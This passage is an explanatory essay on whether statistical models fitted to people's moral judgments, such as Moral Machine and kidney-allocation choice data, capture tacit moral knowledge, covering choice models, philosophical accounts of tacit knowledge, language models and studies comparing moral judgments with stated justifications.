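# Tacit moral knowledge in data: how to read models that learn from human moral judgments

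## What tacit moral knowledge is and how models learn from judgments

Tacit moral knowledge is knowledge that shows in how a person judges moral cases but that the person cannot fully put into words. Since about 2016, researchers in computer science and psychology have collected moral judgments by survey, in one case tens of millions of them, and fitted statistical models to them. The result is a learned moral model, which predicts how people will judge new cases. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to write down the moral rules first, and the judgments may also capture what people know but cannot say.

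When an epidemic leaves a hospital with more patients than ventilators, a clinician called a triage officer decides who gets one. The officer might choose confidently between two patients, explain the choice by the better chance of recovery, and then concede on a second look that the chances were about equal. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) describe real triage similarly in *Computational ethics*. Even detailed hospital policies leave room for discretion, and clinicians often fill it with implicit principles they may not be aware of. These principles may vary between clinicians and may be inconsistent. Awad and colleagues suggest that a machine-learning algorithm could search past allocations for factors that no official framework lists. Ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would have to decide whether any factor it found was a sound criterion or an unfounded bias.

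Michael Polanyi (1967) gave the best-known statement of the general point in *The tacit dimension*, where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives examples. A cyclist keeps his balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he does it. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Medical students read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook but still have to learn at the bedside how to spot it. An outside observer can sometimes say more about a skill than the performer can. Motion studies, for example, identify some of the muscular acts behind a skill, though Polanyi thought such studies always incomplete. A statistician who fits a model to people's moral judgments is similarly trying to describe from the outside how they make them.

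Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge a person can state when asked. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: explicit knowledge, which suitable questions can draw out; implicit knowledge, which people have without being aware of it; and tacit knowledge, which they cannot articulate. Usage varies, and the reference entry *Knowledge, Implicit vs Explicit* uses "implicit" for what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The two-way split is enough for reading a fitted model, because the model receives only choices, and a choice looks the same in the data whether the person could not state the reason, had never noticed it, or could have stated it if asked.

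The two kinds also mix within a single judgment. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Many said that weighting each feature of a patient and adding up the weights came closest to what they were doing. When pressed for the weights, they could say which features mattered more, but not how much more.

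### Where the judgments come from

Most of the evidence comes from two settings. The larger is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. A self-driving car has lost its brakes. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor answers one question: "What should the self-driving car do?" Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, and the dilemmas vary nine factors:

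- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- crossing legally or jaywalking
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status

Visitors answer thirteen dilemmas per session. The site generates nearly all of them from about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones. The visitors were self-selected, however, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to take the data as the "final word" on what societies prefer.

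The kidney studies are far smaller and closer to a decision that hospitals face. A participant sees short descriptions of two patients and chooses who should get the one available kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built eight fictional patients from three features: age 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. They asked 289 online workers to judge all 28 possible pairs. The young, otherwise healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of the comparisons that included them.

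Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants sixty pairs a session for up to ten sessions over two weeks, and included the same six pairs in every session. On the contested pairs, people departed from their usual answer roughly 10 to 18% of the time. Repeating pairs lets a researcher distinguish a firm judgment from a nearly random one. The Moral Machine data do not allow this for any one visitor. More recently, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) presented paired kidney choices to language models as well, and found that some of them gave a patient's family dependents less weight than people did.

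### From a judgment to a conclusion

The triage officer's judgment goes through four steps before it becomes a published sentence such as "people favour the young". A person turns a judgment into a survey answer. Researchers turn the answers into a dataset by describing each case as a list of features, which are properties the model can use, such as a patient's age. A fitting procedure turns the dataset into a model, and a reader draws a conclusion from the model. Each step can lose information or add something that was not there before.

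The survey answer can only be "A" or "B", so a dataset would record a hard choice exactly like an easy one. One person whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed picked a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Other interviewees wanted facts that the descriptions left out. People in that position may guess the missing facts, and guess differently next time, so their answers would depend on details that weren't in the description.

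Researchers also choose which features to include. Before running their comparisons, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Eighteen responses named dependents, such as children. The team kept only the three most popular categories, so the comparisons left out dependents, and no analysis of the answers could have found a weight for them. Age topped the list with 80 mentions, but the instructions had given age as an example, which the team said probably inflated the count.

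The model's form then limits how it can represent people's judgments. Several of Keswani's interviewees cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. A model that adds the same amount to a patient's score for every dependent gives weight to a second dependent, which those interviewees did not.

The last addition comes from readers, who may take the scores to mean more than they do. The scores in Freedman's results reflect only how often people pick one patient profile over another. The most popular profile has a score of 1.00 and the runner-up 0.24, but Freedman and colleagues reject the interpretation that the first is "more than four times as important to save". They used the scores only to break ties between matchings that gave kidneys to the same number of patients, and they do not advocate using them in a real exchange.

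### The choice model

Nearly all of this work rests on one small piece of mathematics, the choice model. It scores each option as a weighted sum of features and turns the difference in scores into a probability of choice. A weight is the number the model attaches to a feature, and it says how strongly that feature moves the prediction. In symbols:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

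P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score B − score A)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The second formula turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model uses two features from Boerstler's first study, with a weight of 0.5 per decade of life gained from the transplant and 0.8 per child dependent.

| Patient | Decades gained | Dependents | Score |
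|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3 |

B's score is 0.3 higher, so the model predicts that people will choose B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 1/1.74, or about 57%. If B had a second dependent, B's score would rise to 2.1 and the probability to 75%. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50%.

The ratio of such weights gives the trade-off between the two factors. Here 0.8 divided by 0.5 is 1.6, so one dependent offsets 1.6 decades, or sixteen years, of life. Their overall size shows how predictable the choices are. Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off unchanged but raises B's chances from 57% to 65%. The 57% describes wavering if the model learned from one person's answers, but if it learned from a crowd's, the figure may reflect disagreement among people who never waver.

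The kidney researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who proposed it for paired comparisons. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) apply the same formula to the Moral Machine. They first translate the characters into eighteen more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor", and then give each feature a weight.

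Researchers cannot observe the weights, so they estimate them from people's answers. For any candidate set of weights, the model assigns a probability to each answer people gave, and the simplest procedure keeps the set that makes all the answers together most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 choices on each pair. Respondents pick *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. The best-fitting scores predict 64, 71 and 59. The match is not exact because only the relative sizes of the three scores matter, which leaves two adjustable numbers to reproduce three proportions.

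A model may match the answers it was built on only because it has fitted random variation in them. Researchers therefore set some answers aside and report held-out accuracy, the share of judgments predicted correctly among those not used to fit the model. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to the first eight answers in each visitor's session and tested it on the other five. Even a good model usually can't score perfectly, because people's choices vary. If someone chooses patient B 57% of the time, a model with the right weights will predict B and be wrong 43% of the time.

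Eight answers are too few to determine eighteen weights, so the result also depends on the prior, the assumption about likely parameter values that a Bayesian model starts with and updates using data. Kim and colleagues assumed that each person's weights lie on a bell curve around the average of that person's group, and that the group's average lies somewhere around zero. The fewer the answers, the more the result depends on these assumptions. Sivill, who refitted the model with other priors on other data, argues that readers can interpret results only relative to the modeller's assumptions.

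### Four claims a reader might draw

A reader might conclude from a model that fits well that it predicts people's judgments, that it describes how they judge, that it contains their tacit knowledge, or that it shows what is right. These conclusions need different evidence, but published work does not always distinguish between them.

High held-out accuracy is direct evidence that a model can predict moral judgments for people and cases like those in its data. A good score on Moral Machine visitors is little evidence that the model can predict how judges or nurses would decide.

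A claim that the model describes how people judge is a claim about the steps in their heads. Kim and colleagues make this claim when they write that their model "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas". They support it with response times, which were longer for dilemmas where the model put the probability near one half. This is weak evidence, since people would probably slow down over close calls whatever procedure they were following. Awad and colleagues allow that visitors to the same website may have weighed all nine factors or followed a rule as simple as always letting the car go onward. People can reach the same verdict by different methods, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that the method may matter more, because people asked to trust a moral decision want to know how it was made.

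The claim that a model has learned tacit knowledge has two further requirements. First, the weights must contain something that people could not have put into words themselves. Nobody can establish this from people's choices alone, so someone has to ask them. Second, what the weights contain must count as knowledge. A hidden regularity in a triage officer's decisions might reflect clinical judgment gained through experience, or it might reflect a prejudice against patients who miss appointments, and a model would fit either equally well.

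Whether a model shows what is right is a question for normative ethics, the study of what is actually right and wrong, while a record of judgments belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of the moral beliefs people hold. The two can conflict. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, but visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues conclude that a government that follows the commission will have to explain itself when a car kills a child, not that the commission should give way. Another forty million answers would measure the preference more precisely, but they would not make the commission's reasons any better or worse.

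## Deciding what kind of tacit knowledge data could carry

Whether a model can capture tacit moral knowledge depends on what makes the knowledge tacit. A triage officer who cannot explain a choice between two patients might be applying a rule without noticing it. The officer might instead have learned to see what a case requires without any rule, be exercising a practised skill, or be drawing on standards that belong to the profession as a whole. Each possibility implies different predictions about how far a model trained on the officer's judgments would generalise, how many judgments it would need, and where it would go wrong. Most of the philosophers who developed these accounts weren't writing about statistical models, so the predictions below are inferences from their views.

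### Hidden rules

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared the sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "cat the mat on sat the" is not a sentence, though few could state the rules it breaks. Linguists look for principles that match speakers' judgments, and these go far beyond the grammar taught in school. Rawls thought an accurate description of people's moral sense might likewise need principles that nobody cites in everyday argument.

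John Mikhail later turned the comparison into a theory of moral grammar, working largely with trolley problems. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Most people think diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is wrong, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously analyse an action into ends, means and side effects, and then apply rules much like those of criminal law, including a ban on harming someone as a means.

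If Mikhail is right, a model should generalise widely from fairly few cases, as long as its features include whatever the rules operate on. Suppose 90% of people approve of the diversion and 10% approve of the push. A model whose only features are the numbers saved and killed receives the same description of both cases. Given equally many answers to each, its best prediction is 50% approval for both, and more answers would not improve it. Adding one feature that records whether the death is a means or a side effect would remove the error.

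A good fit would still not show that people use these particular rules, because different rules can produce the same judgments. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. Martin Davies answered it in 1990 by looking at causes inside the system. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out the three conditions that Davies placed on tacit knowledge of a rule:

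- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism produces them all. Davies asks for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that share a meaning also share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

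Budding illustrates the conditions with a toy network that names the city where a tourist attraction is located. The network might handle every sentence about the Eiffel Tower through one mechanism, or it might have memorised each sentence separately, and its answers could be the same either way. But altering the shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower, whereas altering one memorised sentence would change only one answer.

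On this account, a dataset of judgments cannot by itself establish that people tacitly know a rule, and neither can the structure of a model fitted to it. The choice model has one weight for dependents, which affects its prediction for every patient with children. The researcher introduced this common factor by choosing the formula, and it would be there even if each respondent had judged every case in a different way.

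### Trained sensitivity without rules

Other philosophers doubt that there are rules to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the doubt to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part". John McDowell gave it its best-known modern form in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that anyone who tried to write that sensitivity down as a code, however subtle, would eventually meet a case in which applying the code mechanically seemed wrong. He concluded that what the kind person knows is not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of general rules gives the right verdict in every new case.

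Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further. In the strongest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers defensible, some moral principles may exist, but good moral thinking does not depend on them, and they are at best "crutches". Dancy's main argument is that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and not in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motive for the view is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too.

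Particularists usually make two claims: that no finite set of exceptionless principles settles moral verdicts, and that the same feature can count in different directions. Neither implies the other, and Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz accept the first but reject the second. A model can easily represent the case of the stolen book, with a weight of +2 for "borrowed from this person" and −2 for "borrowed from this person, who stole it". Such a term is evidence that reasons vary with context, but not that verdicts can't be codified, because a formula containing it is still a rule.

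Such terms become a problem when there are many of them. If each of the Moral Machine's nine factors is treated as simply present or absent, a model that adds up separate effects needs nine weights. Giving every pair of factors its own effect adds 36 more, and doing the same for every group of three adds another 84. If any combination could have its own effect, there would be 512 cases, and knowing the answer to one would not help predict the others. Particularists would add that real cases have no fixed list of factors.

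People can handle new cases, so a sensitivity of McDowell's kind must somehow extend beyond the examples that trained it. A model that imitated it should do well on cases resembling those in its data and improve as the examples became more varied. It should fail on unforeseen combinations, and no amount of data would guarantee that it judged the next one correctly.

### Skill

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued that knowing how to do something cannot consist in consulting rules. Suppose that acting intelligently always required considering a rule first. People can consider rules well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one. To do it intelligently they would need to consider another rule, and so on without end. A triage officer may have a hospital policy of favouring the patient with the better prognosis, but at some point the officer has to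 judge well, without consulting another rule, whether the policy applies to a particular patient. Ryle's regress has less force against Mikhail's rules, which are supposed to operate without anyone considering them.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, described how skill develops. Learner drivers change gear at the speed the instructor gives them. Experienced drivers respond to the sound of the engine and the state of the road, and may not be able to say at what speed they change gear. The Dreyfuses extended this account to ethics, arguing that a morally experienced person mostly responds to the situation directly and turns to principles when that response fails. Hubert Dreyfus had already argued in 1972 that rule-based AI would fail. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), his reason was that skilled performance rests on embodied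 know-how that rules cannot capture.

On this account, the source of the judgments matters more for a learned moral model than their number. Most members of the public have never allocated a kidney, so their survey answers contain no skill in doing it. Practising clinicians' decisions would be a better source, and a model would probably need many such decisions, because on this view experts respond to a very wide range of situations. The model would probably fail wherever clinicians rely on something the records leave out, such as a patient's colour or breathing. The Dreyfus brothers also warned that a neural network could generalise from the same examples in a way no human would, because what seems similar to people depends partly on human bodies and needs.

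### Knowledge held by a community

The sociologist Harry Collins objects to treating tacit knowledge as one thing, and in 2010 he distinguished three kinds, which Chuma and colleagues summarise. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because of circumstances and may become explicit later. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and a machine can in principle reproduce it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins sees no prospect of making it explicit in the foreseeable future.

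*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates relational knowledge with an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally left a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which was essential, but the builders did not need to know that. The explanation, inductance, became common knowledge only later. A triage team could have a similar habit, and the right survey question might reveal it.

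Collective knowledge is harder to record because it changes with the society that holds it. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to vary with the company and the occasion. The same greeting in another setting may come across as a joke or as hostile. A model trained on a community's judgments should therefore work within that community for a while, but fail as standards shift or when someone applies it elsewhere. More data from the same period would not help, because even forty million answers from 2016 would still describe the standards of 2016.

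### Does learning require a pattern?

The dispute over rules has a direct bearing on whether a model could work at all. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that ordinary moral learning refutes the more radical kinds of particularism. Their target is the claim that right actions are "shapeless", meaning that they have nothing in common that a person could describe without using moral words. The argument runs as follows:

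1. Moral words apply to actions because of how the actions are. Two actions that are alike in every descriptive respect cannot differ in that one is right and the other wrong.
2. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples, and then apply them to cases they have never met.
3. If right actions had nothing descriptive in common, the examples would give no guidance about new cases. Two learners could start from the same examples, go on in entirely different ways, and neither would be making a mistake.
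4. In fact people go on in broadly similar ways, understand one another's verdicts and recognise errors.
5. So right actions share a descriptive pattern, and people who have learned the words are tracking it.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept that reasons vary with context, so their argument does not dispute Dancy's stolen book example. In their own example of how descriptive information changes a verdict, breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. These reversals do not require reasons to vary. If the broken promise has a fixed weight of −1, the life saved +5 and the later deaths −20, the total goes from −1 to +4 to −16.

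Particularists can accept most of this argument and still deny that morality is codifiable, because a learnable pattern need not be a statable rule. People recognise a friend's face from many angles but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. Pettit (2023) argues in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* that people similarly use many words to pick out properties they cannot define. Pettit's explanation is that they become sensitised to instances, act together, and teach one another. McDowell's claim about kindness survives if kind acts form a pattern that people can learn but cannot state as a rule.

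A bolder reply denies that the pattern is descriptive. Right actions may be alike in drawing the same response from people with a certain upbringing and certain concerns. An outsider who lacked those concerns would see only a miscellaneous list. But something in each case must trigger the response. If a finite brain reliably responds to some cases and not to others, some function of their describable features separates the two groups, even if that function is hopelessly complicated.

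Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the stronger claim directly and concludes that shapelessness is still a "live option". The first step of the argument does not rule it out, because an endless list of particular right actions with nothing else in common would still give identical verdicts on identical cases. The dispute therefore depends on whether people could learn from examples that share no pattern, and on that question Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to have the better argument.

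A successful model would settle only part of this dispute. If a network could predict moral verdicts across a very wide range of new cases from descriptions alone, that would be strong evidence that a descriptive pattern exists. In one sense, the network's weights would also write that pattern down, as several billion numbers, but nobody could read those numbers as principles, cite them to justify a decision or teach them to a medical student. The weights therefore wouldn't be a code that a person could apply, which is what McDowell said could not exist.

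Researchers can try to measure the gap between learning a pattern and stating it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so for creative and professional work in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 317 million human preference judgments on 2.8 million texts. They compared two kinds of model. One received scores on criteria that a computer program could check or that a language model could apply from a written description, such as whether a paper "compares to appropriate baselines". The other was also trained on the texts themselves. They used the term "articulability gap" for whatever the second model could predict beyond the first.

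A gap might appear only because the researchers had missed some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched with four automatic methods and estimated how much they had missed, based on how often each new round of searching turned up new criteria. The gap remained in every field. By their estimate, stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and for between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, and none of the tasks asked for moral judgments. The results do show that, although stated criteria account for most of the shared preference, a model can learn regularities in human evaluation that an extensive search for such criteria misses.

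### Small networks trained on killing and letting die

The philosopher Marcello Guarini had tested the particularists' position on moral cases two decades earlier, with much smaller networks. Each case briefly described someone killing another person or letting them die, sometimes with a motive or a consequence, such as "Jack kills Jill in self-defence". The network took in the description one element at a time, kept a trace of what had come before, and classified the act as permissible or impermissible. Guarini trained it on cases with verdicts but gave it no rules, then tested it on new combinations, most of which it classified acceptably.

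This seems to favour the particularists, since the network learned from examples alone, but Guarini drew a more mixed conclusion after examining how the trained network represented cases. A trained network places each case at a point in an abstract space, with cases it treats as similar close together. Guarini found this arrangement hard to explain if a feature's significance depends entirely on the whole case. It was easier to explain using contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an act", which other considerations can outweigh. The choice model's weights express standards of this kind.

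Guarini also looked at how people revise their verdicts. One method is to find a contrast case, which is almost identical to the original but seems to deserve a different verdict, and ask whether the difference between the cases matters. Someone who says it does has come close to stating a principle. Guarini concluded that particularists had some real insights but might be underestimating the role of certain principles.

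The experiments are weak evidence about whether moral knowledge can be codified. Guarini showed that a system can learn to classify moral cases without receiving rules, but this leaves open whether rules could describe what it learned. The cases used such a small vocabulary of acts, motives and consequences that a person could probably have written a short list of rules that did as well as the network.

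Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons give a reason to keep the two apart. They argued in 2007 that a principle can be built into a system's lasting structure without the system ever representing it, consciously or otherwise. In a coin-sorting machine, for example, the widths of the slots send small coins to one tray and large coins to another, but the machine contains no statement of that rule. Moral principles could be part of a person in the same way, shaping judgments without appearing as a thought. If so, failing to find a stated rule in someone's head, or in a network, does not show that the judgments are unprincipled.

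In a 2009 paper, Horgan and Timmons considered how people pick out what is relevant from everything they know, which programs built on explicit rules have long failed to do. They took this difficulty as support for the view that exceptionless principles cannot fully capture morality, even though people can master it. The hidden-rules account and the trained-sensitivity account could therefore both be partly right, since a person's judgments may embody many contributory principles without following a complete code.

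### Tacit knowledge in language models

Language models, which are large neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, raise the question again on a much larger scale. Whether anything inside them counts as tacit knowledge is a separate question from how closely they match human moral judgments. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". The inputs about coffee therefore share no single property, and nothing ensures that they all reach the same mechanism.

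Budding replies that Davies's requirement of an identical shared property is too strict. The first layer of a language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Inputs with similar lists can still reach the same mechanism, so Budding requires only that inputs be close to each other.

Budding's evidence for such mechanisms comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They found the components that contributed most to the model's answer about a particular fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and altered them so that the model placed the tower in another city. The model gave the new location even when they phrased the prompt differently. When the new location was Berlin, it described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Its answers about other facts mostly stayed the same.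 This pattern would result from a common mechanism but not from memorised sentences.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased prompts or changed unrelated answers. Another team found that editing other parts of the network changed a fact just as well, so the method for locating a fact may not find the mechanism that produces it.

The experiments also concern facts, and a moral version would be harder. A researcher would have to alter whatever in the model represents an act as breaking a promise, then check that verdicts change in all cases of promising but not in cases of theft. Budding's weaker condition might cause trouble here, because descriptions of killing and of letting die can be close in meaning even though many people see a decisive moral difference between them. Davies's conditions also don't require the rule to be correct. After the edit,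 the model held the false location of the tower in the same way it had held the true one. Budding acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word for such a state, and leaves the dispute aside.

Collins and Thorne are far more sceptical. Chuma and colleagues present Collins and Thorne's paper as a reply to Budding, but Collins and Thorne do not cite Budding. They ask whether a language model has access to the settings in which people acquire collective tacit knowledge, whereas Budding asks how a network is organised inside.

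Their main evidence is a study of how physicists decide what to ignore. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins listed eight reasons, including subtle points of style and never having heard of the journal. Only one reason, how much the journal's authors cited one another, looked as if it could be turned into a formula, and even then nobody could say where to draw the line. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this kind of judgment through conversation in small, closed groups of experts, while language models learn from what people have written down. They think the argument applies to every kind of knowledge. In fields such as the science of Covid lockdowns, where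 judgments vary with moral codes and social context, they find it very hard to see how computers could contribute.

Collins and Thorne also ran a test based on the Monty Hall problem. A car is in one of three boxes and a goat is in each of the others. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In their version, the game takes place after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all twenty language models they tried advised switching. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

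The comparison is small, and Collins and Thorne discarded four of the fourteen human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. The models are also well over a year old. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would get the puzzle right because people had discussed it in writing or developers had inserted the answer. A later success would therefore fit their theory and the rival theory, that models have become better at reasoning, equally well. Only a puzzle that nobody has written about yet could help decide between the two.

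Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that language models fail whenever a question is really new, is no longer tenable. Chuma and colleagues describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that came to light in July 2026 with the help of the AI model Fable. Collins and Thorne allow for machine discoveries in fields with settled methods and little disagreement, and might count this part of mathematics among them. Ethics is not such a field, so the counterexample doesn't refute their narrower claim about collective knowledge.

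Collins's own career gives some reason to doubt even that claim. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts how Collins joined the gravitational-wave physicists as an observer in the mid-1990s and by the end of the decade was taking part in their technical discussions without being a physicist. If talk alone can teach someone that much, a model that learned from enough of it might learn a lot too. Collins and Thorne respond that Collins still could not fully judge as the physicists did, because he lacked a general apprenticeship in physics. They accept that models able to handle speech might one day learn from a community in a more structured way, but they deny that current models do.

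Like a model trained on text, a model fitted to survey answers has no access to the conversations, but its data are the verdicts of people whom those conversations have already shaped. Spangher and colleagues found that the articulability gap tended to be wider in fields where more people took part in the judgment, with a moderate correlation of 0.46. They note that this is what one would expect from Collins's idea of collective knowledge. However, the gap consists of preferences that a trained model predicted. If it reflects collective tacit knowledge, the data contained some of that knowledge, though only as it stood when people made the judgments.

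## Comparing what people say with what they choose

In most experiments on how much moral knowledge is tacit, researchers collect judgments and explanations from the same people, then check whether the explanations account for the judgments. If they do, a reader can learn little from a model fitted to the judgments that those people could not have said themselves. When the explanations fall short, the judgments may reflect knowledge that people did not put into words, but respondents may also have misunderstood the question or not believed the story.

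### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people can state three principles that their judgments follow:

- the action principle: harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by failing to act
- the intention principle: harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect
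- the contact principle: harm caused by touching the victim is worse than equal harm caused without touching them

They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one of these respects. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows it enough to save five people further along the track. Evan uses a man's body in the same way, but drops him off the bridge by pulling a lever, without touching him. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also happens to drop a man in front of it there. Evan's plan works only if the boxcar hits the man, while Dennis's would work just as well if it missed him. Comparing Frank with Evan isolates contact, and comparing Evan with Dennis isolates intention.

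Visitors to a research website rated each scenario from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The analysis covered 332 people, and their average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction in 17 of the 18 pairs. Cushman and colleagues then showed people up to five pairs that they had rated in line with a principle, and asked them to justify the difference. A justification counted as sufficient if it pointed to a factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings, even if it was not the principle under test. The 526 usable justifications divided as follows, with some falling under more than one heading:

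| Justification | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Offered a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Assumed facts not in the story, or claimed a slip | 10% | 32% | 29% |

People's ratings followed both the action principle and the intention principle, but they could usually state only the first. This is good evidence that some moral knowledge is tacit, at least for these mostly English-speaking volunteers, a quarter of whom had some formal education in moral philosophy. The intention principle changed their ratings by only 0.24 to 1.12 points on the seven-point scale. People might find weak effects harder to explain, but the three principles still differed in how often people could state them when Cushman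 and colleagues allowed for the size of the effect. They also point out that people may have worked out a sufficient justification only when asked for it. The 81% who could put the action principle into words may therefore not have had it in mind when they judged.

Most people could identify the contact principle, by contrast, but some of them then rejected it. One participant admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that "that view is hard to justify now". A model fitted to these ratings would learn a weight for physical contact that some of the raters would want to remove. People's choices can therefore reflect principles they would reject once somebody pointed them out, as well as principles they cannot state.

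Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, examined the intention principle on its own with a large web sample, and also found that people's justifications often failed to account for their judgments. Later work suggests that the part people can't explain may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and gave evidence that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these representations. For example, people might see someone who pushes a man as more of a cause of his death than someone who fails to save him, and therefore blame the first person more. If so, part of what a model learns from moral judgments is how people describe events in general.

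The judgments revealed the intention principle only because someone had designed scenarios to bring it out. A survey that never varied intention would not have revealed the principle, just as Freedman's comparisons could reveal nothing about dependents.

### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy made the bolder claim in 2000 that people hold on to some moral judgments with no reasons at all. They interviewed 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia about several stories. In the most famous, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a student gave a reason for disapproving, the interviewer pointed to the detail in the story that ruled it out. At the start 20% of the students said that what the siblings did was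 OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others gave up looking for reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

The finding greatly influenced moral psychology, although the direct evidence for it was limited to this one study, according to the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018). In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the interview had discouraged the students from giving reasons they had all along.

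They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (an average rating of 83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

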